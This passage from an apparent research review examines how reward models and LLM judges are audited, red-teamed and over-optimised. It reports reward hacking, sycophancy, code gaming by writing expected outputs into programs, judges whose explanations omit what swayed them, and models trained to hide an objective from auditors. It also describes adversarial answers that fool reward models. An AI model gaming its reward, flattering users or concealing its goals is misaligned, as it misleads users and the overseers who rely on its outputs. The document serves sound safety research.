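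The explanations did much better on an easier test, which was to predict which of the two answers had scored higher. The best explainer's explanations did this correctly 92% of the time, although only 48% of them passed both edits. An explanation can predict the score without identifying what raised it, because behaviours often occur together. If a reward model favours detail and detailed answers also tend to be polite, "it is more polite" can predict the score well even when politeness adds nothing to it. An auditor who accepts an explanation because it predicts the scores may therefore try to fix the wrong behaviour.

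The researchers identified six suspected faults from 50 pairs scored by one reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. These include restating the user's details to seem thorough, adding neighbouring topics, and giving a precise range of uncertainty for effect. The last contrasts with the previous study, where reward models marked down a plain "I'm not entirely sure". The two studies used different reward models, but together they suggest that how an answer words its doubt can matter as much as whether it expresses any.

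He and colleagues then wrote these faults into rejected answers and trained the reward model further on the new pairs. On RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to this kind of trick, RM-Mistral-7B rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so about 70% of the gain would have come without any explanations, compared with about 60% for the other two reward models. The audit itself added between 0.4 and 3.1 points.

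### Features inside the network

Other researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for a reward model's concepts in its internal activity. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons, mostly about safety, and split the models' activity into 16,384 features. They selected features that were much more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o then read the passages that activated each selected feature and rated how closely the feature related to safety. It gave 32 features the top rating.

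People rated a random sample of 500 features in the same way, and more than 80% of their ratings matched GPT-4o's exactly. That supports the labels but doesn't show that the features affect the reward. To test whether they do, the researchers used the features to choose training pairs, reversed the preferences in those pairs, and trained a new reward model. Reversing a small number of pairs greatly reduced the model's accuracy on safety but barely affected its accuracy on chat. Auditors can evidently use the features to find the comparisons in a dataset from which a reward model learns about safety.

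A feature's label can still mislead. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as content that engages in or promotes harm. The feature's reported contrast is positive, which by the paper's formula means that it was more active in the preferred answers. Perhaps it responds to answers that mention a harm while declining to help with it. Someone who read only the label would probably conclude that the reward model penalises whatever activates the feature.

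In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compute the reward as a weighted sum of features, Σ wᵢzᵢ, where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its learned weight. An auditor can therefore calculate exactly how much each feature contributed to a score. Changing one weight changes the scores of only those answers in which that feature is active. When they changed the weights of safety features, scores changed as intended on safety data and hardly changed on other data.

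The arithmetic is clear, but it involves many features. With the reported settings, a Llama model of 8 billion parameters has 65,536 features, up to 192 of which are active for any answer. Here too, GPT-4o wrote the feature descriptions. Half the original network still determines when a feature such as "ethical considerations" is active, and that half is as hard to read as before.

### Rewards built to be readable

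A simpler design scores named qualities, such as helpfulness and verbosity, separately and adds the scores with weights. An auditor can then see that an answer gained points for helpfulness and lost a few for length. Zhang and colleagues object that nobody can see why the helpfulness score is high, and that people have to rate every quality, which costs more and invites more disagreement. The comparison with EloEverything offers a small test of this design. ArmoRM, one of the ten reward models, uses it and was the one that ranked "Gödel, Escher, Bach" first among the site's items. Separate scores didn't prevent this odd result, though they might help someone find out which quality produced it.

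Oprea and Bâra add four measured quantities to an ordinary reward model: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses, and how similar it is to the prompt. On HH-RLHF, the best version had an AUC of 0.84, compared with less than 0.74 for models given only the text. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen preferred answer scores above a randomly chosen rejected one.

The weights on these four quantities are easy to read but also easy to misinterpret. The text network processes the whole answer, so its score can also depend on length. If it adds 0.5 to long answers and the visible length term subtracts 0.2, the reward model favours long answers even though the length term alone would penalise them. The design also includes terms that combine each quantity with the text features. In the researchers' analysis, single quantities had weak effects and mattered mostly in combination, so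 an auditor can't judge any of the four weights alone.

Rubrics are easier to read than either design, but a language model still gives the verdict on each criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examines whether a rubric's text helps predict the verdict, regardless of the answer. Suppose 90% of answers to medical questions meet the criterion "advises seeing a doctor". A judge could then be right 90% of the time by always marking the criterion as met, without reading the answers. An auditor can test whether the verdicts depend on the answer by removing it, or replacing it with an unrelated one, and checking whether they change.

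### Whether a judge's reasons drive its score

When a language model explains its verdict, the explanation is useful for an audit only if it gives the considerations that produced the verdict, however readable it makes the reward seem. One way to test this is to change something irrelevant, see whether the verdict changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the change. *The Silent Judge* (2025) sets out such a test, with labels that attribute each answer to an expert, a person, a language model or an unknown source, or date it to 1950 or 2025.

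*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports results for six judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. Labelling an answer as expert-written or newer shifted verdicts in its favour, but the judges almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations. Some judges acknowledged them more often on factual questions than on creative writing, where the labels could change many verdicts without appearing in a single explanation. All six judges are well behind the models of late 2026, and a newer judge might acknowledge the labels more often. Still, the result shows that a judge's explanation can't be assumed to be a complete account of its verdict.

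Asking a judge to work through written criteria doesn't necessarily reduce its preference for padding. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, gave five judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of summaries with the same content, then padded one summary in each pair with redundant text. The padding made judges without criteria 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to choose that summary. The increase was 9 to 14 points when judges were told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, although applying the conciseness criterion should have made them less likely to choose it.

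In a procedure that worked better, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting supporting passages, and then gave scores using only those notes, which it could no longer change. Padding then moved its choices by at most two points. In another test, judges saw false labels and then true ones. Ordinary judges changed their verdict 76% to 85% of the time, compared with 5% to 22% for judges with fixed notes. The fixed notes are also more useful to an auditor because the score depends on them by design. They can still be slanted, since the judge has seen both summaries when it writes them.

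Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries and report no repeated runs or confidence intervals. They also report that explanations drifted by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, when labels changed but the verdict did not. By their formula, the vectors representing the two explanations' meanings would have to point in largely opposite directions, which is implausible for two comments on the same pair of texts. The large shifts in verdicts are firmer evidence than the drift figures.

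An audit can also compare a judge's reasons with those that people gave. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) split experts' comments into separate points and counted how many appeared among a judge's five main reasons. In one example, the user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips within a limit of 100. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the answer that the experts preferred. o3 noticed that the other answer broke the limit and left out the product's name, and it matched three of the experts' four points. o3-mini praised the emoji and the layout, and it matched none of the four points.

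The best of 19 models matched only about 40% of the experts' points. Part of the shortfall comes from the test, because the experts gave as many as seven points and a model's list of five can match at most 71% of seven. The comparison between models is more informative. o3 and o3-mini picked the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's reasons matched the experts' only about half as well, a difference that a test of verdicts alone would have missed.

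Wang and colleagues also found that training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. When they rewarded it for its reasons as well, the match rose from 25% to 37%. *Judging the Justification* (2026) trains the judge without experts' comments, by favoring better-supported arguments among judgments that reach the same correct verdict. Both methods should improve the reasons auditors read, but they don't guarantee that those reasons produced the verdict. A judge could learn to write what experts would say and still decide on other grounds. To find out, an auditor has to edit the answer and see whether the score changes accordingly, as with a reward model that gives no reasons.

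### What "inspectable" can mean

The main objection to the audit argument is that a scalar reward model is itself a large neural network, so replacing an opaque policy with an opaque scorer may not seem like progress. This is mostly correct. Nobody in these studies read a reward model the way one reads a set of rules, and even describing the features inside the network required another language model. A reward model is "inspectable" at most in the sense that people can query it with little compute and that its output is a single number.

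Querying a reward model takes little compute when the auditor already has answers to score, because the model doesn't have to generate any text. Open-ended searches take more. A language model computes the probability of every possible next token in one pass, whereas scoring every one-token answer took up to 256,000 passes through a reward model. Scoring every two-token answer would take about 66 billion passes.

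A reward model is easier to audit than a policy mainly because it outputs a single score. An auditor can edit an answer and subtract one score from the other to see how much the edit changed the reward. To learn the same thing from a policy, the auditor would have to collect and judge many answers. When Christian and colleagues examined the probabilities that trained policies assigned to words in response to the same question, they mostly found common words such as "The" and "A".

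An auditor could run the same editing tests on a DPO policy's implicit reward. But every edit changes the wording, and implicit rewards often misjudge new wording, so the auditor couldn't easily tell whether the behaviour under test or the new wording had changed the score. This makes an explicit reward model easier to audit, even though its network is no easier to understand.

An audit can't show that a reward model has no flaws. If an auditor checks 3,000 random answers and finds none that the model badly overrates, it could still badly overrate as many as one in 1,000. At that rate, best-of-64 sampling would draw at least one such answer for about 6% of prompts, and training a policy against the score may make these answers more frequent.

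### Who gets to look

These audits used reward models with public weights, or ones the researchers had trained themselves. In 2025, Christian and colleagues wrote that no major company or nonprofit laboratory had openly released a reward model. The Allen Institute for AI has since done so, and Fein and colleagues tested one of its models. But the reward models behind the most widely used assistants remain private, so we can learn little about them from published audits.

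The European Union's AI Act gives regulators a partial view of how general-purpose models are trained. Providers must keep technical documentation and supply it to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Annex XI requires the documentation to include the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For models that pose systemic risk, it must also describe adversarial testing, alignment and fine-tuning, where applicable. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

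The annex doesn't mention reward models. A provider with a staged pipeline could describe its reward in a few paragraphs without sharing any scores, and a provider that used DPO could describe its loss and its data. So the duty applies to both routes, but it requires only a description, which is much less than the access an audit needs. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model and request technical access to it, but doesn't specify whether this power covers a separate network used only in training.

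Outside evaluators may get closer. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each group works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

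Employee-level access could include reward models if ordinary employees can query them, and an audit with an agreed scope might or might not cover them. These arrangements don't establish that any outsider can examine the rewards used to train Claude or GPT. To repeat the editing tests, an assessor would need to submit answers of their own choosing and see the raw scores. Checking a repair or a feature would also require access to the reward model's internal activity, and tracing a fault to its source would require the preference comparisons and the model that training started from.

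## Red-teaming the reward, and whether its faults reach the policy

An auditor usually tests a reward model on ordinary answers or edited copies of them. Training is a harder test because it makes high-scoring answers more common, including those that score highly only because the reward model overrates them. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Developers can look for overrated answers before training by deliberately attacking the reward model, which is called red-teaming. This helps with oversight only if faults in the reward tend to become faults in the policy, and if repairing the reward leads to a better policy.

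### How a rare error takes over

Suppose a reward model gives 999 of every 1,000 answers a score equal to their true quality, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The remaining answer has a true quality of −3 but gets a score of 6, higher than practically every correctly scored answer. Best-of-N sampling then picks a misscored answer whenever the sample contains one.

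| N | Chance of picking a bad answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.58 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.84 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 4.99 | −0.71 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 6.00 | −3.00 |

True quality peaks at about 2.0 with around 70 samples, and at 1,000 samples users would be better off with a single answer. The reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline. A standard accuracy test wouldn't help much either, because the reward model would rank about 99.8% of random pairs correctly.

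If the developer repaired nine in ten of these errors, quality would peak at about 2.7 with around 500 samples. That is seven times as many samples as before the repair, but peak quality would rise by a much smaller factor, because the best ordinary answer improves slowly as the number of samples grows.

### Measuring over-optimisation

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers at every stage, and asking people to judge them each time is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model.

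If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed two simple formulas:

- Best-of-N sampling: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. With best-of-N, quality returns to its starting level at twice the distance d where it peaks, and with reinforcement learning at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

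Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results and less over-optimisation. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy didn't over-optimise sooner. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but didn't raise the curve, so it was less protective than its place in the standard objective suggests. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

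The decline in quality must come from errors that are worse among unusual answers, as in the best-of-N example. A reward model might learn from ordinary data that longer answers are better, for instance, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the decline. If noise and true quality are both normally distributed and vary equally, an answer that scores 2 points above average is 1 point better on average, so choosing higher scores still improves quality, though by less than the scores rise.

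New comparisons should reduce the problem. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training into k rounds, and refitting the reward model to fresh feedback in each, would add b·d·log k to the gold reward. At the distance where a single reward model gives its best result, two rounds would add 69%. They didn't test this calculation, which assumes that every round follows the same curve. Their experiments also can't detect errors that the gold model shares with the smaller reward models.

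Later work suggests that different faults appear at different points in training. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tracked Llama 3.1 8B during training. When the policy exploited a preference for long answers, true performance peaked early and then declined. When it exploited a preference for agreeing with the user, the score and true performance rose together for a long time before they separated. In programming, they separated earliest and most abruptly, once the policy had found ways to exploit the tests. A developer therefore can't assume that an amount of training that is safe for one fault is safe for another.

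In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) extend the same reasoning to AI feedback and programmed checks. A program that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a valid proof and to invented reasoning that reaches the right result. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that all these rewards compress what people want into a simpler score, and that stronger optimisation exploits what the score leaves out.

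### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that over-optimisation also occurs in direct training, which has no separate scorer. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third direct method called SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty (low β), most 6.9-billion-parameter policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data.

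The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline in win rate with IPO. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, though a quadratic in d fitted about as well. A penalty on length changed the results without removing the decline, so the policies weren't only exploiting length. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no clear relationship with the win rate, so it wasn't a useful warning of over-optimisation.

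Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to comparisons that constrain the policy too little. They show, as do Xu, Fu and colleagues, that a policy can minimise the DPO loss while giving most of its probability to an answer that appears in none of the comparisons. In a small simulated task with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that weren't in the data.

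Removing the reward model therefore changes how training goes wrong, but it leaves the underlying problem that a limited set of comparisons gives little information about unusual answers. PPO samples answers and reinforces the ones that the reward model overrates, so it finds and exploits the reward model's errors. Offline DPO doesn't sample answers during training, and its policy drifts into regions that the data don't cover, where the answers may or may not be bad. Rafailov and colleagues trained only with offline direct methods, so their experiments don't show whether these over-optimise more than PPO.

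### Searching for high-scoring bad answers

To red-team a reward model, its developer searches for bad answers that the model scores highly. People or a stronger judge confirm that the answers are bad, then the developer retrains the model to reject them and repeats the search on the retrained model. Random sampling rarely finds such answers, so *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to write them.

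Their method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model as a rough check on the one under attack. If the target model's score for an answer is R₁ and the second model's score is R₂, the attacking policy earns

R₁ − λR₂

as long as R₁ is above the average for that prompt. Otherwise it earns much less. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12. With λ at 10, an answer that scores 1 on the target model and −2 on the second earns 21, while an answer that scores 3 and 0 earns only 3. The search therefore favours answers that the second model scores very badly, even if the target's score is only a little above average.

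The method then keeps only the answers with an unusually high value of R₁ − λR₂. This value's correlation with true quality was −0.05 among an ordinary model's answers and −0.70 among the attacking policy's. Disagreement between reward models is thus a good sign of a bad answer only when it is extreme, which is a reason to use it to find attacks rather than as a penalty throughout training.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading open reward models. An attack succeeded if the reward model scored the attacking policy's answer above one that a judge considered better. The table gives success rates under three kinds of judge, and a fault that the attack exposed in each model.

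| Reward model | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Answers that could score highly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | The prompt repeated |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Text without punctuation |

Four people judged 50 pairs for each method, so the human figures are approximate. Even so, Llama 405B clearly missed most of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model that the human judges recognised. A developer who relied on Llama 405B alone would have thought the reward model far more robust than it was. The human judges found that an older method, which swaps words for synonyms, succeeded only 13% to 20% of the time.

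To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary answer as preferred. No person checked these pairs, which saves labour but relies on the filter to keep good answers out of the attacks. The researchers added about 1,000 pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. However, the search depends on a second reward model and can miss errors that both models share, so a failed attack doesn't establish that the reward model is sound.

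### Training a detector against the attacker

Beigi and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and train a separate network, the Auditor, to detect answers that exploit it. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activity. Another policy, the Hacker, learns to write answers that score highly and escape detection, while the Auditor learns to distinguish them from answers that people preferred. The developer then freezes the Auditor and trains an ordinary policy with PPO on

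R(x, y) · A(x, y)^γ

where R is the original score, A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and γ is 2 or 3. In one test, the reward model gave genuine and exploitative answers nearly the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, an estimate of 0.89 leaves 79% of the score, and an estimate of 0.21 leaves 4%. The formula needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would raise it. Preference data don't determine where zero lies, so the developer has to choose a suitable scale.

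Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three faults:

- Sycophancy, or how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed.
- Length, or the average number of tokens in an answer.
- Code gaming, or how often the policy exploited the tests it could see, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program.

They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1. The last column is the share of programming problems that the policy solved on hidden tests.

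| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length | Code gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| PPO with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
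| PPO with the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three faults the most and kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness. Three other defences, including an average of several reward models, did better than plain PPO but worse than the Auditor on every fault. The pattern was the same for the other two language models, although the table of results has no error bars. The table is also hard to reconcile with the training curves. Beigi and colleagues report that true performance in programming fell below that of the starting model, but in the table the PPO policy solved more problems than the starting model. The curves and the table may use different measures.

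The last two rows make the most useful comparison because both methods used the Hacker's answers. Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining is a one-off repair that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor keeps checking answers throughout training. But they froze the Auditor before that training began, so the adjusted score is also a fixed reward, and a policy could over-optimise it in a longer run. The Auditor more likely did better because it was built to detect exploitation and reads internal activity that a single score leaves out.

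That activity seems to contain signs of exploitation that are partly general. An Auditor trained on sycophancy also detected exploitation of length fairly well, and vice versa, but neither was much better than chance at detecting code gaming. The researchers acknowledge that the method may miss faults that come from the preference data. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, similarly found that reward models designed to be robust can still favour biased answers when bias and quality go together.

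### Policies trained on repaired rewards

So far, repairing reward models has done more to make training safer than to improve the best policy. When Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against a reward model repaired with Adv-RM, the policy stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In their simulated setting, where they could measure true reward, the best result was only slightly higher than with the ordinary reward model. This resembles the best-of-N example, where removing most of the errors allowed much more optimisation but improved the peak less.

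Training that stays stable for longer is still useful, because developers often don't know when to stop. But two rounds of Adv-RM took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. A developer who can have people check the policy often might get much of the benefit by stopping early. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policies worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another.

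Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the Hacker's answers, which cut sycophancy from 67.6% to 43.1% but also cut helpfulness from 79.2 to 70.4. With GPT-4o as judge, the resulting policy still did slightly better overall than plain PPO, beating the starting model in 64.8% of comparisons against 62.3%. PPO with the Auditor reached 71.8%. Repairing a fault can therefore remove some useful behaviour too, as happened when researchers removed single directions from a reward model's features.

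Both methods need a reward model to attack, but Adv-RM doesn't need a staged pipeline afterwards. It produces preference pairs that a developer could add to the data for DPO, though neither group tested this. If this worked, a developer could red-team a reward model and then train the policy without using that model.

### When a fault in the reward reaches the policy

Whether a fault spreads depends on how often the reference policy already produces the faulty answers and on how strongly training pursues the reward. Suppose the reward model gives all answers the same score, except for a faulty kind that scores 1 higher. If the reference policy gives a faulty answer with probability p, the formula for the best policy raises that probability to

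p·exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(1/β))

With p at one in 1,000, faulty answers make up 0.7% of the best policy's output when β is 0.5, 13% when β is 0.2, and 96% when β is 0.1. If p is one in a billion, they make up about 0.002% even when β is 0.1. Whether the same reward error is disastrous or irrelevant therefore depends on p and β, which an auditor can't learn from the scores alone.

This may explain why deliberate attacks and ordinary training exposed different faults. Bukharin and colleagues also trained policies directly against the three reward models, for three times the number of steps that gave the best performance. People judged 18% to 24% of the resulting answers to be successful attacks, compared with 79% to 100% for Adv-RM. In the simulated setting, many of the over-optimised answers were still good, with only small quirks such as too much formatting. A policy trained to find errors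 can reach gibberish that ordinary training would rarely produce, so the number of faults found by red-teaming is a poor predictor of the final policy's behaviour.

### Two faults that OpenAI traced to its rewards

Two accounts from OpenAI give more direct evidence that faulty rewards affect released models. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it on 28 April. In its first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

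OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

For example, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user-rating signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4 in the combined reward. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, even though neither signal has changed. Auditors therefore need to test the combined reward that developers use, with its final weights.

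The case supports the premise that reward faults reach the policy, but it isn't a controlled test. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and the company reports no experiment that removed only the new signal. Red-teaming that signal against user ratings might not have revealed the problem, because users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went ahead because the other results were good.

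The link between reward and policy is better documented in the second case. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions, about 78 times the rate in other responses. To examine the reward used to train that personality, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". Answers with the words tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The answers may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a test that adds only the word, but it is consistent with the personality's frequent use of "goblin".

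OpenAI had applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. The company suspects that answers containing the words also entered the data for later supervised training. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality. To remove the habit, the company had to filter the training data as well as drop the reward.

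An audit of the Nerdy reward could have predicted more goblins under the Nerdy prompt, but not their spread to other conversations. In both cases, people noticed the behaviour before they looked for its cause in the rewards. Explicit rewards helped the goblin investigation because OpenAI could query each signal separately to find the one responsible.

### Policies that learn more than their reward

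A policy can also misbehave in ways that its reward never encouraged. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built such a policy in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They wrote documents describing 52 invented faults in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate even when it doesn't belong, and trained a language model on these documents. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the faults, ending with reinforcement learning that used a simulated reward model with those 47 faults and no preference on the other five.

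The policy came to exploit the other five as well, along with new faults described only in its prompt. It had learned something closer to a general rule, to do whatever reward models score highly, than a list of rewarded habits. A perfect audit of the simulated reward model would have found the 47 faults but given no reason to expect the policy to exploit the rest. The set-up is artificial, since the researchers had to supply documents describing the faults. Still, published research on the faults of real reward models could enter a language model's training data and have a similar effect.

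Direct training doesn't prevent this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. A classifier counted how many of the invented faults each answer exploited, and the researchers paired high-count answers with low-count ones. The resulting policy again exploited faults that they had left out of the training pairs. A version trained only on the high-count answers, without comparisons, generalised less well.

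Marks and colleagues also trained their policy to hide its objective, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams had the model and a sample of its training data, and all three discovered the objective. The fourth could only send prompts to the model and failed. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, stresses how much the successful teams relied on the training data. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues later found that searching the data by meaning, a simpler method, would also have worked. The task may have been unrealistically easy for the teams with data, because the training documents described the faults explicitly.

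The replication suggests that the task is hard without the data. After Sheshadri and colleagues trained their policy to conceal its objective, the policy almost never revealed it, even when the questioner already knew it. One internal feature became active where the policy exploited a fault, but the researchers didn't test whether an auditor who didn't know the objective would have understood that feature. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with different hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare auditing tools on more than one kind of fault.

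## Reusing one reward model for several policies

Auditing and attacking a reward model takes a lot of work, but one audit could serve several uses. Developers could use the audited model to train later policies, filter training data, choose among sampled answers and compare versions of a language model. A DPO policy's implicit reward could serve some of the same purposes, but less reliably, because it is often inaccurate on wording that was not in its training data.

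### Separating the goal from the behaviour

In 2018, Leike and colleagues made an early case for reuse. They separated learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. Developers can then use a more capable agent in the same set-up as algorithms improve. To decide whether to trust the system, people can compare the reward model with users' judgements and separately check whether the policy does what the reward model favours.

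This supports reusing the set-up more than reusing a finished reward model. In the proposal, the reward model keeps learning from users while the agent trains, and Leike and colleagues warn against freezing it. They reproduce an example in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's reward kept rising while its score in the game fell sharply. They add that a reward model may need adjusting to a particular agent's weaknesses, which would make it harder to share.

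### What benchmark scores predict

A developer reusing a published reward model usually looks at its benchmark scores first. The original benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher in chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher *RewardBench* scores were associated with worse policies.

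*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test with 1,865 prompts in six areas. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The paper also checks whether scores on the test predict a reward model's success in two uses.

For best-of-N sampling, a Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, and each of 113 reward models picked one. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The researchers used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger models got too many of the 16 right for the picks to distinguish the reward models. The benchmark may therefore be less informative for developers sampling from a strong model.

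For PPO, they trained the same Tülu model against 17 reward models. The model averaged 54.1 over nine tests before this training, and DPO on the Tülu comparisons had raised that average to 60.3. The table gives the lowest and highest result in each group. Skywork develops reward models and publishes preference data.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tülu, fitted to Tülu comparisons or to both sets | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
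| Two built on Tülu, fitted only to Skywork comparisons | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately bad ones | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The Llama-based reward models were the best at picking answers but among the worst for training. The one with the highest benchmark score improved the policy by only 0.4 points. In the closest comparison, the researchers fitted reward models to the same data with the same settings, starting from either Llama Instruct or Tülu. The Llama version scored at least 9 points higher on the benchmark but produced a policy at least 3 points worse. Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct both come from the same pretrained model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause these opposite results.

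Without the three bad reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is about −0.7, although that figure depends heavily on which reward models the researchers chose. They also tested only reward models with the policy's own tokenizer, so the experiment doesn't cover reuse between unrelated model families. They advise developers to "take the recipe" of a high-scoring reward model and refit it to their own policy.

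Newer work also suggests that a reward model's benchmark score may not predict how well a policy trained on it will perform. *R-Align* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in separate runs with two generative reward models that had similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving and the other collapsed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that its scores predict both best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do, at least for judgements tailored to individual users.

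### Why the best teacher depends on the policy

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers. Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both give the same ranking, so best-of-N sampling picks the same answer with either. But reinforcement learning raises or lowers each answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average, so the second reward model produces much smaller changes.

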